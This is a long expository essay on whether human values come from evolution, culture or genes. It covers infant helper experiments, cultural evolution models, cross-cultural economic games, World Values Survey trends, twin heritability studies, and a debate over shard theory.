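Moral preferences in babies would be evidence that people don't get all of their morality from their parents and teachers. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old infants a puppet with eyes as it tried and failed to climb a hill. One character, the helper, pushed it up from below, and another, the hinderer, pushed it down. Offered both characters, 26 of the 28 infants reached for the helper. Other infants preferred the helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the hinderer.

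If infants reached at random, a result that lopsided would happen about once in 660,000 tries. But they may have been responding to something other than helpfulness. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) noted that the climber bounced at the top after being helped and collided with the hinderer on the way down. In its experiments, infants favoured whichever character was paired with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that infants preferred the helper when the climber kept its eyes on the top of the hill, which made its goal clear.

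Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone ran an animated version with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015), Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues twice tried to repeat a related experiment with a box. Neither attempt reproduced the original result, in which 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper.

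*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin (2024), reports the largest test. Thirty-seven laboratories tested infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and the final analysis included 567 infants. About 49% of those who saw the climber chose the helper. Among those who saw the characters push a lifeless object, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up. The researchers concluded that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier studies had estimated, develops later or doesn't exist.

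Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, have since found a preference using a different story and measure. Eleven-month-olds watched puppet shows over Zoom in which one puppet returned a lost ball and another took it away, and then looked more at the helper. But when a puppet acted out of character in one of five scenes, the preference became doubtful or disappeared. Woo and colleagues also cite pooled analyses that find an overall preference even with the failures included. Such analyses can overstate an effect if laboratories leave disappointing results unpublished, so the 37-laboratory study, whose plan was fixed from the start, deserves more weight on the hill experiment itself.

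Even a reliable result wouldn't show where the preference came from. An eleven-month-old infant has spent most of its life being fed, carried and comforted by helpful people, and may have learned to like them.

### When is a motive an adaptation?

In 1966 the biologist George Williams argued that researchers should call a trait an adaptation only when the evidence forces them to. Blood is red because of the chemistry that lets it carry oxygen, but the redness does nothing useful in a vein, so it is a *by-product*. To show that a motive is an adaptation, a researcher needs to identify a problem that ancestors faced repeatedly and show that the motive's details fit that problem too well to be due to chance. The motive should also develop reliably under different upbringings, and the evidence should count against rival explanations such as ordinary learning.

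Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that biologists often skipped most of this. Biologists thought of a plausible use for a trait, called the trait an adaptation, and switched to another explanation if the first one failed. This criticism applies more strongly to explanations of motives than of bones, because motives leave little fossil evidence. Someone could say that people gossip because it helped their ancestors track cheats, make friends or attack rivals, and excavation can't show which explanation is right.

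Evolutionary psychologists reply that they test claims about how the mind works now, and use evolutionary accounts only to decide what to look for. Two of them, Cosmides and Tooby (1987), criticised researchers in *From Evolution to Behavior* for applying evolutionary theory directly to behaviour instead of using it to find the psychological mechanisms that produce behaviour.

Their best example is again about siblings. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides reasoned that seeing their mother nurse a baby gives an older child an excellent clue that the baby is a sibling. A younger child can't have seen the older one being nursed, so must rely on years of living together. In a survey of about 600 people, younger siblings who had lived with an older one for longer tended to be more disgusted at the thought of sex with them. The length of time made little difference for people who had seen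 their mother caring for the younger sibling as a baby.

The same clues also predicted how willing people were to do a sibling favours or donate a kidney to them. Boredom with anyone they have lived with for years wouldn't explain this, because it doesn't make people generous. Nobody would have looked for this pattern without the evolutionary theory, and the data could have contradicted the theory.

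That answers the objection that evolutionary claims about this motive can't be tested, but other motives need their own tests. *The Evolutionary Psychology FAQ* says that researchers in the field are "betting" that natural selection designed the structure of thought as it designed the body. The bet is reasonable for thirst and fear. Yudkowsky's *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* also includes honour among the feelings that show signs of design by natural selection, but nobody has found anything as specific for honour as the sibling clues.

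### Why universal doesn't mean evolved

People in every known society use fire, but they learn how to make it. They could have kept the skill from common ancestors, copied it from neighbours or discovered it separately because it is so useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of hunters who all throw their spears pointed end first. Nobody needs a gene for that, since anyone who tries the other end soon learns that it works less well.

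The same could be true of the seven moral rules. A village that praised people for stealing from each other and breaking promises would have trouble storing food or defending itself. The villagers might notice and change their ways, or lose out to a village with better rules. Curry and his colleagues found what we would expect if people had an evolved moral sense, but sensible people without one might have arrived at much the same list. Tooby and Cosmides themselves count some universals as by-products of adaptations or as results of several adaptations working together.

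Evolution may have played a part even where societies differ in what people want. Tooby and Cosmides expect many adaptations to respond to local conditions, much as skin tans in strong sun. Two peoples with the same evolved psychology could therefore want different things because one lives with famine and the other with plenty.

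## How much do values differ between cultures and change over history?

Living with famine or plenty may change what people want, but people also learn many of their values from each other. *Cultural evolution* is change in a population's beliefs and values as people copy, alter and drop ideas. It doesn't require genetic change, so a society's values can change a lot within a few generations.

Humans rely heavily on copying each other. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, note that people are weak, slow and bad at climbing trees, yet foragers settled everywhere from the Arctic tundra to the Australian deserts. Henrich, an anthropologist, argues that they did this by building up know-how that nobody could have worked out alone. People who learn from others how to build a kayak can also learn from them what to admire and despise.

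### Copying, teaching and punishment

The simplest way to learn a value is to do what most people do. In 1985 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson published a model of this. If a share p of a village holds a value now, the share after the next round of learning is

p′ = p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where D measures conformity. When D is 0, each learner copies one person at random and the share stays the same on average. When D is 1, each learner looks at three people and copies the majority.

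Suppose D is 0.5 in two villages, and 60% of people in one village and 40% in the other think that a good man shares his food with distant cousins. After one round of learning the shares are 62.4% and 37.6%, and after eight rounds they are about 91% and 9%. Even if the villagers had the same genes, income and way of learning, the modest difference at the start would lead the villages to opposite values.

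People also copy those who do well. A young hunter may not know why an older man brings home so much meat, so it makes sense to copy his arrows, his habits and perhaps his prayers. Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that people evolved to pay special attention to those whom others already admire. A good hunter's views on marriage can then spread because people admire his hunting.

Parents, priests and teachers pass on values deliberately, and neighbours enforce them. If following a rule takes each villager five hours of work a month, but breaking it means losing help worth ten hours, everyone is better off obeying, whatever the rule is. Boyd and Richerson modelled this in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Punishing takes effort, so in their model villagers also punish those who fail to punish.

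Punishment can therefore keep a harmful rule going for a long time. Competition between groups limits how long this lasts, because a village whose rules leave it hungry or undefended may shrink, lose a war or start copying its neighbours.

### Dividing money in 15 societies

In the *ultimatum game*, an experimenter gives one player a sum of money and asks them to offer a share to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. University students usually offer 40% to 50% and often refuse offers below 20%. By comparison, a second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a first player who expected this would offer almost nothing.

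Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *Economic Man in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, reported on the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58%.

| People | Country | Main livelihood | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | Forest farming | 26% |
| Hadza | Tanzania | Foraging | 33% |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | Forest farming | 37% |
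| Au | Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 43% |
| Orma | Kenya | Herding | 44% |
| Aché | Paraguay | Foraging and farming | 51% |
| Lamalera | Indonesia | Whale hunting | 58% |

The Machiguenga made the lowest offers, and the second players refused only one of 21. Lamalera men hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by strict rules, while Machiguenga families mostly work on their own.

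Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more, and where they depended more on working with people outside the family. Together these two factors explained about two thirds of the variation between groups in the team's first analysis. Individual differences such as age and wealth didn't explain the offers. In a second set of experiments, published in 2010, offers were again higher where people bought a larger share of their food.

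Trade may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, or people who already deal fairly may find it easier to trade. A correlation across 15 groups can't distinguish between these explanations.

Inferring values directly from the offers is also risky. Suppose an offer of 20% has an even chance of being accepted and an offer of half is certain to be. A selfish player who offers 20% gets 40% of the money on average (half of 80%), while one who offers half gets 50%. So a selfish player who expects strangers to reject low offers will make the same offer as a generous one.

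The game can mean different things to different players. Some Au players refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt. Orma players compared a related game, in which players contribute to a common fund, to *harambee*, the Kenyan custom of collecting money for projects such as a school. These players may have been following local rules for gifts and collections rather than expressing a general view about fairness.

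Henrich and colleagues found that the way people played the ultimatum game often resembled their everyday life, but the Hadza were a partial exception. They share meat widely, yet they made low offers and refused many. Neighbours ask a successful Hadza hunter for a share, which nobody could do in the game. Average offers were also 40% in large camps and 27% in small ones, so a single figure for the Hadza hides a lot of variation.

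Curry and his colleagues found that people in many societies approve of dividing things fairly. The games suggest that people who agree on this may still differ by a factor of two on how much to give a stranger.

### Prosperity and freedom

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up poor or in danger put order and survival first, while people who grow up safe and comfortable care more about freedom and self-expression. He and Christian Welzel tested this with the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981. Welzel uses the term *emancipative values* for values that favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. People who hold them tend to accept divorce and homosexuality and to care less about whether children are obedient.

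According to *Cultures and Persons*, Welzel found that emancipative values rose in almost every country sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49 countries, wealth and emancipative values each predicted a rise in the other. However, many countries joined the survey late, and Welzel filled in some missing periods by assuming that their values had changed at the same rate before they joined as after. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* (2026) cites a separate study in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011.

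Some of this change may be an evolved response to safety and plenty, so XiXiDu couldn't count all of it as cultural.

### Are countries' values moving apart?

Inglehart expected countries' values to move in the same direction without becoming alike. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that those values have moved further apart. They analyzed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that the survey had asked in every round from 1981 to 2022. They put each country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the averages were spread.

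The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about the importance of obedience in children and about whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are ever justifiable. The spread for homosexuality rose by 141%. Rich Western countries moved towards more emancipative answers on these seven questions, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

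| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in a child (% who chose it) | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

From roughly 2000 to 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong, so economic growth alone can't explain why the gap between their values widened over that period.

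A gap in values can also open between two countries because one changes earlier than the other. Suppose approval of divorce rises from 10% to 50% in one country over thirty years and then to 90% over the next thirty, and a second country goes through the same change thirty years later. The gap grows from 0 to 40 points, stays at 40 and then closes. A survey that stopped halfway would show divergence, although both countries were heading for 90%.

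Canada and Hong Kong could fit this pattern because acceptance of homosexuality rose in both, but Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience, which doesn't fit. Jackson and Medvedev also found that divergence slowed. In 33 countries with data from three decades, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no clear further change in the 2010s. The survey's eighth round, which began in January 2024, may show whether the gaps have started to close.

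Meanwhile, countries near each other have become more alike. Geographical closeness was weakly related to similarity in values in the first round (0.16) and about twice as strongly related in the last (0.35). This is roughly what one would expect if people copy their neighbours.

Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, suggests that wealth can widen cultural differences by letting people act on values they already had. His evidence comes from China, where growing rice required villages to share labour and irrigation more than growing wheat did. He measured collectivism with census figures such as how many people live alone and how many households contain three generations. The correlation between collectivism and a province's history of rice farming rose from .18 in 1982 to .38 in 2020, although the economies of rice provinces had grown slightly faster than those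 of wheat provinces.

China has only about thirty provinces, so part of that rise could be chance. Talhelm also expects his theory to work better for attitudes than for behaviour that depends on money, such as living alone, which his Chinese measure includes.

Everyday norms, which concern how appropriate a behaviour is in a setting such as an office or a park, have changed in a more mixed way. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 of these norms. People were more permissive overall than in data from twenty years earlier, but less permissive about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Societies that stress care and liberty tended to be permissive in general but stricter about behaviour that causes problems for others.

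### How a society can change when no adult does

Imagine a society with four adult generations of equal size. The table shows how many people in each approve of divorce. Over the next twenty years the oldest generation dies, a new one grows up, and nobody changes their mind.

| Generation | Approve today | Approve in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 20% | |
| Second | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 60% | 60% |
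| Youngest | 80% | 80% |
| Next to grow up | | 80% |
| Society's average | 50% | 65% |

Approval rises by 15 points even though no surviving adult has changed their view. This society would meet XiXiDu's demand for proof of stable values if the demand was about each person's values, but not if it was about the values of a people as a whole.

Researchers call this *generational replacement*, and it fits Inglehart's theory well. If people form their priorities when they are young, prosperity changes a country's average priorities only as people who grew up in comfort replace those who didn't. Jackson and Medvedev therefore suggest that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich long enough to become less religious.

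Attitudes to homosexuality in the United States changed too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. In the General Social Survey, support for same-sex marriage rose from about 12% in 1988 to 68% in 2018. By then, roughly half of American adults had reached adulthood or immigrated since 1988. Even if all of them had been in favour and nobody else had changed their mind, support would have been below 60%. In Pew Research Center surveys, support among Americans born between 1928 and 1945 roughly doubled between 2001 and 2019. Kiley and Vaisey's panels also include individual adults whose views on gay rights changed lastingly.

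People over 60 can therefore change their view of a moral question within twenty years, although most attitudes in the panels moved much less. So a gap between countries can widen because adults change their minds, because younger generations replace older ones, or both. If each survey in a series samples different people, researchers need careful analysis to tell which.

### Children of immigrants

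Children of immigrants have ancestors from one country and grow up in another. They should have the same values as their cousins abroad if values depended only on inherited differences between peoples, and the same values as their classmates if only a person's wider surroundings mattered.

Studies mostly find that immigrants and their children keep some values from their country of origin and adopt some from their new country. In 2009 the economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli reported that American women born to immigrants tended to have more children if women in their parents' country of origin had more. In 2012 Pippa Norris and Inglehart found that Muslim migrants in Western countries held values roughly midway between those of their countries of origin and those of their new countries.

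Francesco Giavazzi, Ivan Petkov and Fabio Schiantarelli followed the descendants of European immigrants to the United States over several generations. Views on cooperation, premarital sex and children's independence moved towards the American average fairly quickly, but personal religious beliefs, political orientation and some family values did so much more slowly.

This test only partly separates genes from culture. Parents pass on both genes and lessons to their children, so a lasting resemblance to the country the family left could come from either. People who emigrate may already have differed from their neighbours, which would make their children look more adaptable than they are. By the third or fourth generation, many families have also married outside the group, so their ancestry is mixed. Still, ancestry can't easily explain why some values change within two or three generations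 while others in the same families don't. How much influence parents have, compared with schools and friends, varies by subject.

### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

The historian Ian Morris gives a much broader account of change in his 2015 book *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. He thinks that people everywhere evolved to care about such things as fairness, love and loyalty, but that how they get energy strongly affects what they count as fair or loyal. He includes the energy in fuel and materials as well as in food.

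| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day | About 5,000 kcal | About 10,000 to 30,000 kcal | Up to about 230,000 kcal |
| Rule by a few | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Large differences in wealth | Bad | Good | Tolerable |
| Men's authority over women | Tolerable | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Often acceptable | Acceptable mainly from rulers | Rarely acceptable |

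Morris argues that each kind of economy ended up with its own typical morality because societies whose values suited their way of getting energy grew at the expense of others. A foraging band that moves every few weeks can't store much wealth, and if a man gives orders, the others may leave. Farmers have fields to defend and pass on, and big farming states needed people to obey landlords and kings. Industrial economies do better when educated people can change jobs and women can work outside the home.

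Some societies don't fit the scheme. Foragers on the Pacific coast of North America had hereditary nobles and kept slaves, probably because salmon runs gave them food worth storing and defending. The classicist Richard Seaford, in a reply printed in the book, pointed to ancient Athens, where farmers took part in government. But Athens also kept slaves and excluded women from politics, so it is only a partial exception.

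The evidence about farmers is also lopsided, because few peasants could write and most surviving texts come from officials, priests and landowners, who had good reasons to praise hierarchy. A peasant who bowed to his lord may have approved of him or only feared him. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, another of Morris's critics, suggested that power and self-interest can distort people's moral views. If so, the morality of farming states may reflect who ruled them more than what farmers valued.

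Jackson and Medvedev's results are also hard for Morris to explain. Fossil fuels powered economic growth in much of Asia, yet average support for emancipative values across the continent hardly changed. Morris could reply, like Inglehart, that values take generations to catch up, but he would need to say how many, because otherwise no recent survey could count as evidence against his theory.

### Has cultural evolution stopped working?

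The economist Robin Hanson is much gloomier about modern values. Morris explains them as a fit with industrial economies, while Hanson, in *Our Big Oops*, argues that nothing now keeps them useful. He compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver steers well enough for the speed and the bends. In his view several things have gone wrong at once:

- Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Nation states merged them into a few hundred, and these now follow a single global elite.
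- War, famine and disease once destroyed cultures with harmful customs, but cultures now rarely die out.
- The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so customs go out of date sooner.
- People admire activists who change customs for reasons that have little to do with survival.

Hanson calls the result *cultural drift*. He exempts technology and business, where firms can easily try new things and fail, and worries about norms that individuals can't easily change alone. His main example is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population to peak and decline, innovation to slow to a halt, and small religious groups with large families to take over within a few centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, for example, and if they kept doubling every twenty years, there would be 13 billion of them in three centuries. This assumes that their children keep living as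 Amish throughout that time.

The survey evidence is mixed on whether there is a single elite culture. National averages have moved apart, which is evidence against one culture taking over. But LSE describes an analysis by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries, in which more educated people tended to have values closer to those of the United States. Russians with degrees were much closer to Americans in their values than less educated Russians were. Education didn't bring people closer to the values of China, Russia or India. Birth rates have also fallen in countries whose values otherwise differ widely. Hanson's claim therefore looks more plausible for educated people and family size than for values in general.

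His forecast about innovation is shakier. In an interview quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Boyd argued that progress now depends less on population size because of scientific institutions, and said he would worry more if the population were 100,000. Hanson replied that Boyd was probably unaware of the relevant economics.

*Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* questions for whom drift is a problem, since cultural selection would be working as it always has if the Amish replaced modern liberals. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their own culture that would be lost, just as admirers of Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. His warning therefore depends on values that he thinks are drifting, but people who hold those values still have a reason to listen.

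The word "drift" may also be misleading, because biologists use it for random change without selection. An idea that spreads because it is entertaining or brings status is being selected, even if the people who adopt it have fewer children.

Hanson also allows for non-random change. Farming cultures taught people to work hard, obey and restrain themselves, and as the pressure to do so eases, people may return to a life more like that of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less religion. If so, some of the newest values in rich countries would be closer to human nature than the ones they replaced, and XiXiDu would be wrong to treat a cultural change as a move away from human nature. Hanson also lists lower fertility as part of this return, but women among the !Kung, a foraging people, had nearly five children each on average, while women in many rich countries now have fewer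 than two.

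## Can the contributions of genes and culture be separated?

Neighbouring villages can develop opposite values without differing genetically. But people within a village also disagree, and some of their disagreements may be associated with genetic differences. Researchers usually study this by comparing twins to estimate a value's *heritability*, the share of the differences in that value within one population that is associated with genetic differences.

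### How twins give an estimate

Identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home with the same parents. So if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how much they care about security, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

Behavioral geneticists divide the differences between people into three shares. *Heritability*, h², is the share due to genetic differences. The *shared environment*, c², is whatever else makes children in the same home alike, such as their parents' income. The rest is the *non-shared environment*, which includes the effects of having different friends and illnesses, as well as measurement error, such as misread questions.

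Suppose security scores correlate .50 between identical twins and .30 between fraternal twins. Identical twins share all the genetic effects and fraternal twins share half of them, so

h² + c² = .50

½h² + c² = .30

The difference of .20 is half the heritability, so h² is .40. That leaves .10 for the shared environment and .50 for the non-shared environment.

Suppose the total variation is 100 units, with 40 from genes and 60 from the environment. The government makes homes and schools more equal, which halves the environmental variation to 30 units. The total falls to 70, and heritability rises from .40 to 40/70, or .57, even though people's genes and the effects of those genes haven't changed.

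The method also assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If such treatment produced .05 of the .50 correlation between identical twins, the true heritability would be .30 instead of .40. Heritability can also be underestimated when people marry others with similar values. These parents may also have similar genes, in which case their fraternal twins share more than half their genes. This makes fraternal twins more like identical twins and lowers the heritability estimate.

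### Twin studies of values

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from about .25 to .86, which excludes the values for which researchers found no clear genetic influence. The shared environment generally mattered less than genes, and the non-shared environment mattered for every value.

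In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath (2011) gave a version of Schwartz's portraits to 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Heritability was .34 for conservation versus openness to change, and .49 for self-transcendence versus self-enhancement. The non-shared environment and noise accounted for the rest.

Younger children can't easily fill in a questionnaire, so Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, used 20 cartoon stickers. Each showed a child in a situation such as helping others or being rich and powerful. They tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins, and each twin separately sorted the stickers by how important they were.

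| Values | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Reported heritability | Heritability in the full model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | .45 | .28 | .47 | .33 (0 to .61) |
| Self-transcendence | .31 | .15 | .29 | .29 (0 to .48) |
| Conservation | .37 | .15 | .31 | .31 (0 to .48) |
| Openness to change | .19 | .20 | 0 | 0 (0 to .40) |

The last two columns differ for self-enhancement because the researchers dropped the shared environment from their model when it didn't clearly improve the fit. This is a common simplification, but it counts any similarity that came from the home as genetic. In the full model, all four intervals include zero. The interval for openness also includes the .34 that Knafo and Spinath found in older children, so the two studies may not disagree.

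Another result from Uzefovsky and colleagues suggests that 174 twin pairs were too few to detect the influence of the home. Children from religious families rated conservation higher than other children did, at 3.35 against 3.13 on a five-point scale. Twins share their family's religion, so the shared environment must affect conservation unless this gap comes entirely from the parents' genes. Yet the best estimate of that effect was zero.

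Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) studied 399 pairs of German twins and their parents in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, because data from twins alone can't show how parents pass on their values. Parents' and children's values were only slightly alike, with most correlations below .20, and shared genes could account for most of the similarity. On average across eight values, genes explained 26% of the differences between children, and the direct influence of parents' own values explained 1%. Correcting for measurement noise raised the genetic share to 37%.

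Timothy Bates's 2025 paper *Genetic origins of Utilitarian versus Kantian moral philosophy* examines moral judgement rather than Schwartz's values. Utilitarians believe the right act is the one that does the most for everyone's well-being. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that Bates analysed questionnaires from 439 identical and 627 fraternal Australian twins. Heritability was .58 for concern for everyone's well-being without favouritism, .42 for willingness to harm some people for a greater good, and .52 for utilitarian thinking overall. Different genes seemed to influence the two attitudes, so people genetically inclined to care about everyone's well-being aren't especially likely to accept harming some people for a greater good.

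Findings about heritability can depend on the questions asked. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) found consistent heritability in answers to moral dilemmas. The only earlier direct test had found little, but it used a questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgements to intuitions about matters like care, loyalty and purity. Later research found genetic influence on answers to such questionnaires too.

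### Why heritability can't explain a whole culture's values

On average, the parents and children in Kandler and colleagues' study both put benevolence at or near the top and power last, which the twin method can't explain. If every German family taught its children to be kind, and all the children learned the lesson equally well, every child's benevolence score would rise but the differences between children would not. The teaching therefore wouldn't show up in any of the three shares. Kandler and colleagues similarly note that parents may teach which values matter most without making their own children differ from other people's.

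The same is true of differences between societies. In the two imaginary villages where copying led to opposite views on sharing food, heritability could be .40 within each village, but genes would explain none of the difference between the villages.

Heritability also doesn't measure what evolution built. People have ten fingers because of their genes, but most people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the number of fingers has low heritability. Thirst may be similar, since nearly everyone has it. Divorce is heritable, but people can't have evolved to end legal contracts. So neither XiXiDu nor XiXiDu's opponents can use heritability, high or low, to show whether a value belongs to human nature.

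### How culture changes heritability

Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021) argue in *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability* that cultural change raises and lowers heritability. In an imaginary example of how this can happen, genes account for 40 of the 100 units of variation in children's self-direction scores. A new kind of school then opens that teaches children to think for themselves, which raises their scores by 10 points. Whether a child attends has nothing to do with their genes.

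| Children who attend | Average score | Total variation | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | .40 |
| Half | 55 | 125 | .32 |
| All | 60 | 100 | .40 |

Heritability falls while the school is spreading, because attending makes some children differ from others. Once everyone attends, heritability returns to its original level, but the average has risen by 10 points, entirely because of culture.

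Culture can also change how much a gene matters. Genes for fair skin strongly affect who gets sunburnt on a beach where nobody wears sunscreen, but they matter less once everybody wears it.

Uchiyama and colleagues therefore predict that heritability will differ between societies, between social classes in some societies, and over a person's life. Some evidence supports all three predictions. Feldman and Ramachandran (2018), in *Missing compared to what?*, cite twin research in which the heritability of smoking differed between white and African American young people. They also cite a review concluding that the heritability of cognitive ability is lower among poor children in the United States than among richer ones. Uzefovsky and colleagues describe a study in which the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood, while the effect of the shared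 environment fell from 44% to 37%.

One reason for the rise with age may be that people increasingly create their own surroundings. A curious girl asks questions, so her teachers give her books, which make her value independent thought even more. Her identical twin gets books for the same reason, so a twin study counts the books' effect as genetic.

### Can cultural inheritance look genetic?

Feldman and Ramachandran are more sceptical about heritability. They argue that when children learn a trait from their parents, researchers can easily mistake the resulting likeness for a genetic one. Estimates of the heritability of IQ fell a lot when researchers allowed for this. Newton Morton's group estimated it at .75 in 1974. In 1982, using more data and a model with a larger role for culture, they estimated it at .31 and cultural inheritance at .42.

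Feldman and Ramachandran also describe a model in which they know the causes because they chose them. Each copy of a genetic variant raises a child's chance of developing a trait by 20 percentage points, and so does each parent who has the trait. Although these effects are equal in size, the environment accounts for about three times as much of the variation as genes do. When they change the model so that one copy of the variant has the same effect as two, and one parent with the trait has the same effect as two, the genetic share is almost twice the environmental share.

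Separating the contributions of genes and culture has been compared to asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length and how much from its width. The question has no answer for one rectangle. But if a hundred rectangles all have the same width, every difference in their areas comes from length. Heritability likewise measures how much of the variation within a particular population comes from genetic differences, so it can change when the population does.

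The objection about parents applies less to the studies of values. Kandler and colleagues included parents in their model and found so little similarity between parents and children that there wasn't much for parental teaching to explain. However, their model assumes that the same genes affect values at 9 and at 40. If different genes matter at different ages, genes explain less of the similarity between parents and children, and teaching could explain more.

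Feldman and Ramachandran also question how useful heritability estimates are in practice. Even if heritability were 95%, a school couldn't tell from that figure whether a new lesson would change its pupils' values.

### Shard theory and Miller's objection

Heritability was also central to a 2022 argument about how people acquire values. Two AI alignment researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, had proposed *shard theory*, partly to work out how AI systems trained with rewards might form values. It holds that evolution gave people some simple reward circuits and a powerful ability to learn, and that people's values develop from these through learning.

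Pope and Turner's main example is a baby drinking juice. The sweet taste sets off an inborn reward, which strengthens whatever brain activity came just before it, such as the activity that made the baby reach for the cup. After many drinks, the sight of juice is enough to make the baby reach. When the child is old enough to picture things that aren't in the room, the same learned tendency makes them plan a trip to the fridge. Pope and Turner call such a tendency a *shard*. In their view, an adult's values are a large collection of shards, each of which affects decisions in situations like those where it formed.

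Turner also argued that evolution could hardly have done it any other way. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, because everyone's tongue is much the same. But people learn concepts like family and death, and the brain cells that represent each concept differ from person to person. Genes can't specify those cells in advance, so they can't simply attach a reward to them.

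Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought this left too little to genes. He pointed out that twin studies find moderate heritability even for abstract political, religious and moral values. Growing up in the same home has relatively little effect, and for many traits heritability increases with age. If people learned their values from experience, one might expect the opposite, since siblings share so many experiences.

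There are several good replies to Miller:

- Genes can affect the rewards. If novelty feels better to some babies than to others because of their genes, identical twins will learn similar values for stimulation, and shard theory predicts heritability too.
- Genes can affect experience. One reader pointed out that if environments are themselves heritable and shape people's values, those values will be heritable as well.
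- The effect of the "shared environment" isn't the effect of culture. The same reader noted that these studies nearly always take place within one culture, so they miss whatever it teaches everyone.

The reader also asked for studies linking particular genetic variants to values. Miller listed some on risk tolerance, impatience, antisocial behaviour, cannabis use and sexual orientation. The reader replied that none of these was a political, religious or moral value, and Miller agreed that good studies of such values didn't exist yet.

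Miller's evidence counts against the view that all babies start with identical rewards and that they come to value different things only because of their homes. But shard theory doesn't require either claim, so heritability alone can't refute it.

Evidence about what people and animals learn easily is a better test. Monkeys learned from film to fear snakes but not flowers, which is only a small problem for shard theory because a simple inborn circuit might respond to a snake's shape. The sibling research is harder to explain. A child who sees their mother nursing a baby and takes this as a sign of kinship has to recognise both their mother and what she is doing. Pope and Turner would need to show how a simple reward could produce that response, as well as generosity towards siblings and disgust at the idea of sex with them.

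### Milk, and learning the rules

Evolution and culture can also change each other over many generations, a process called *gene-culture coevolution*. The best-known example is the ability to digest milk as an adult. Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people produce much less lactase after early childhood, but about a third of adults worldwide still produce it because of genetic variants that spread among peoples who kept dairy animals.

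People in the Near East were using milk about 9,000 years ago, but ancient DNA suggests that the main European gene variant for digesting milk in adulthood was still rare thousands of years later. Once people had herds, those who could drink milk safely had an advantage. In 2022 Richard Evershed and colleagues suggested that this advantage mattered most during famines and epidemics, when diarrhoea from undigested milk could kill.

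Even a modest advantage can make a genetic variant common within a few thousand years. If each copy of the variant raises a person's number of surviving children by 5%, the ratio of copies of the gene with the variant to copies without it grows by 5% every generation. The variant then goes from 1% to 50% of copies in about 94 generations, or some 2,600 years.

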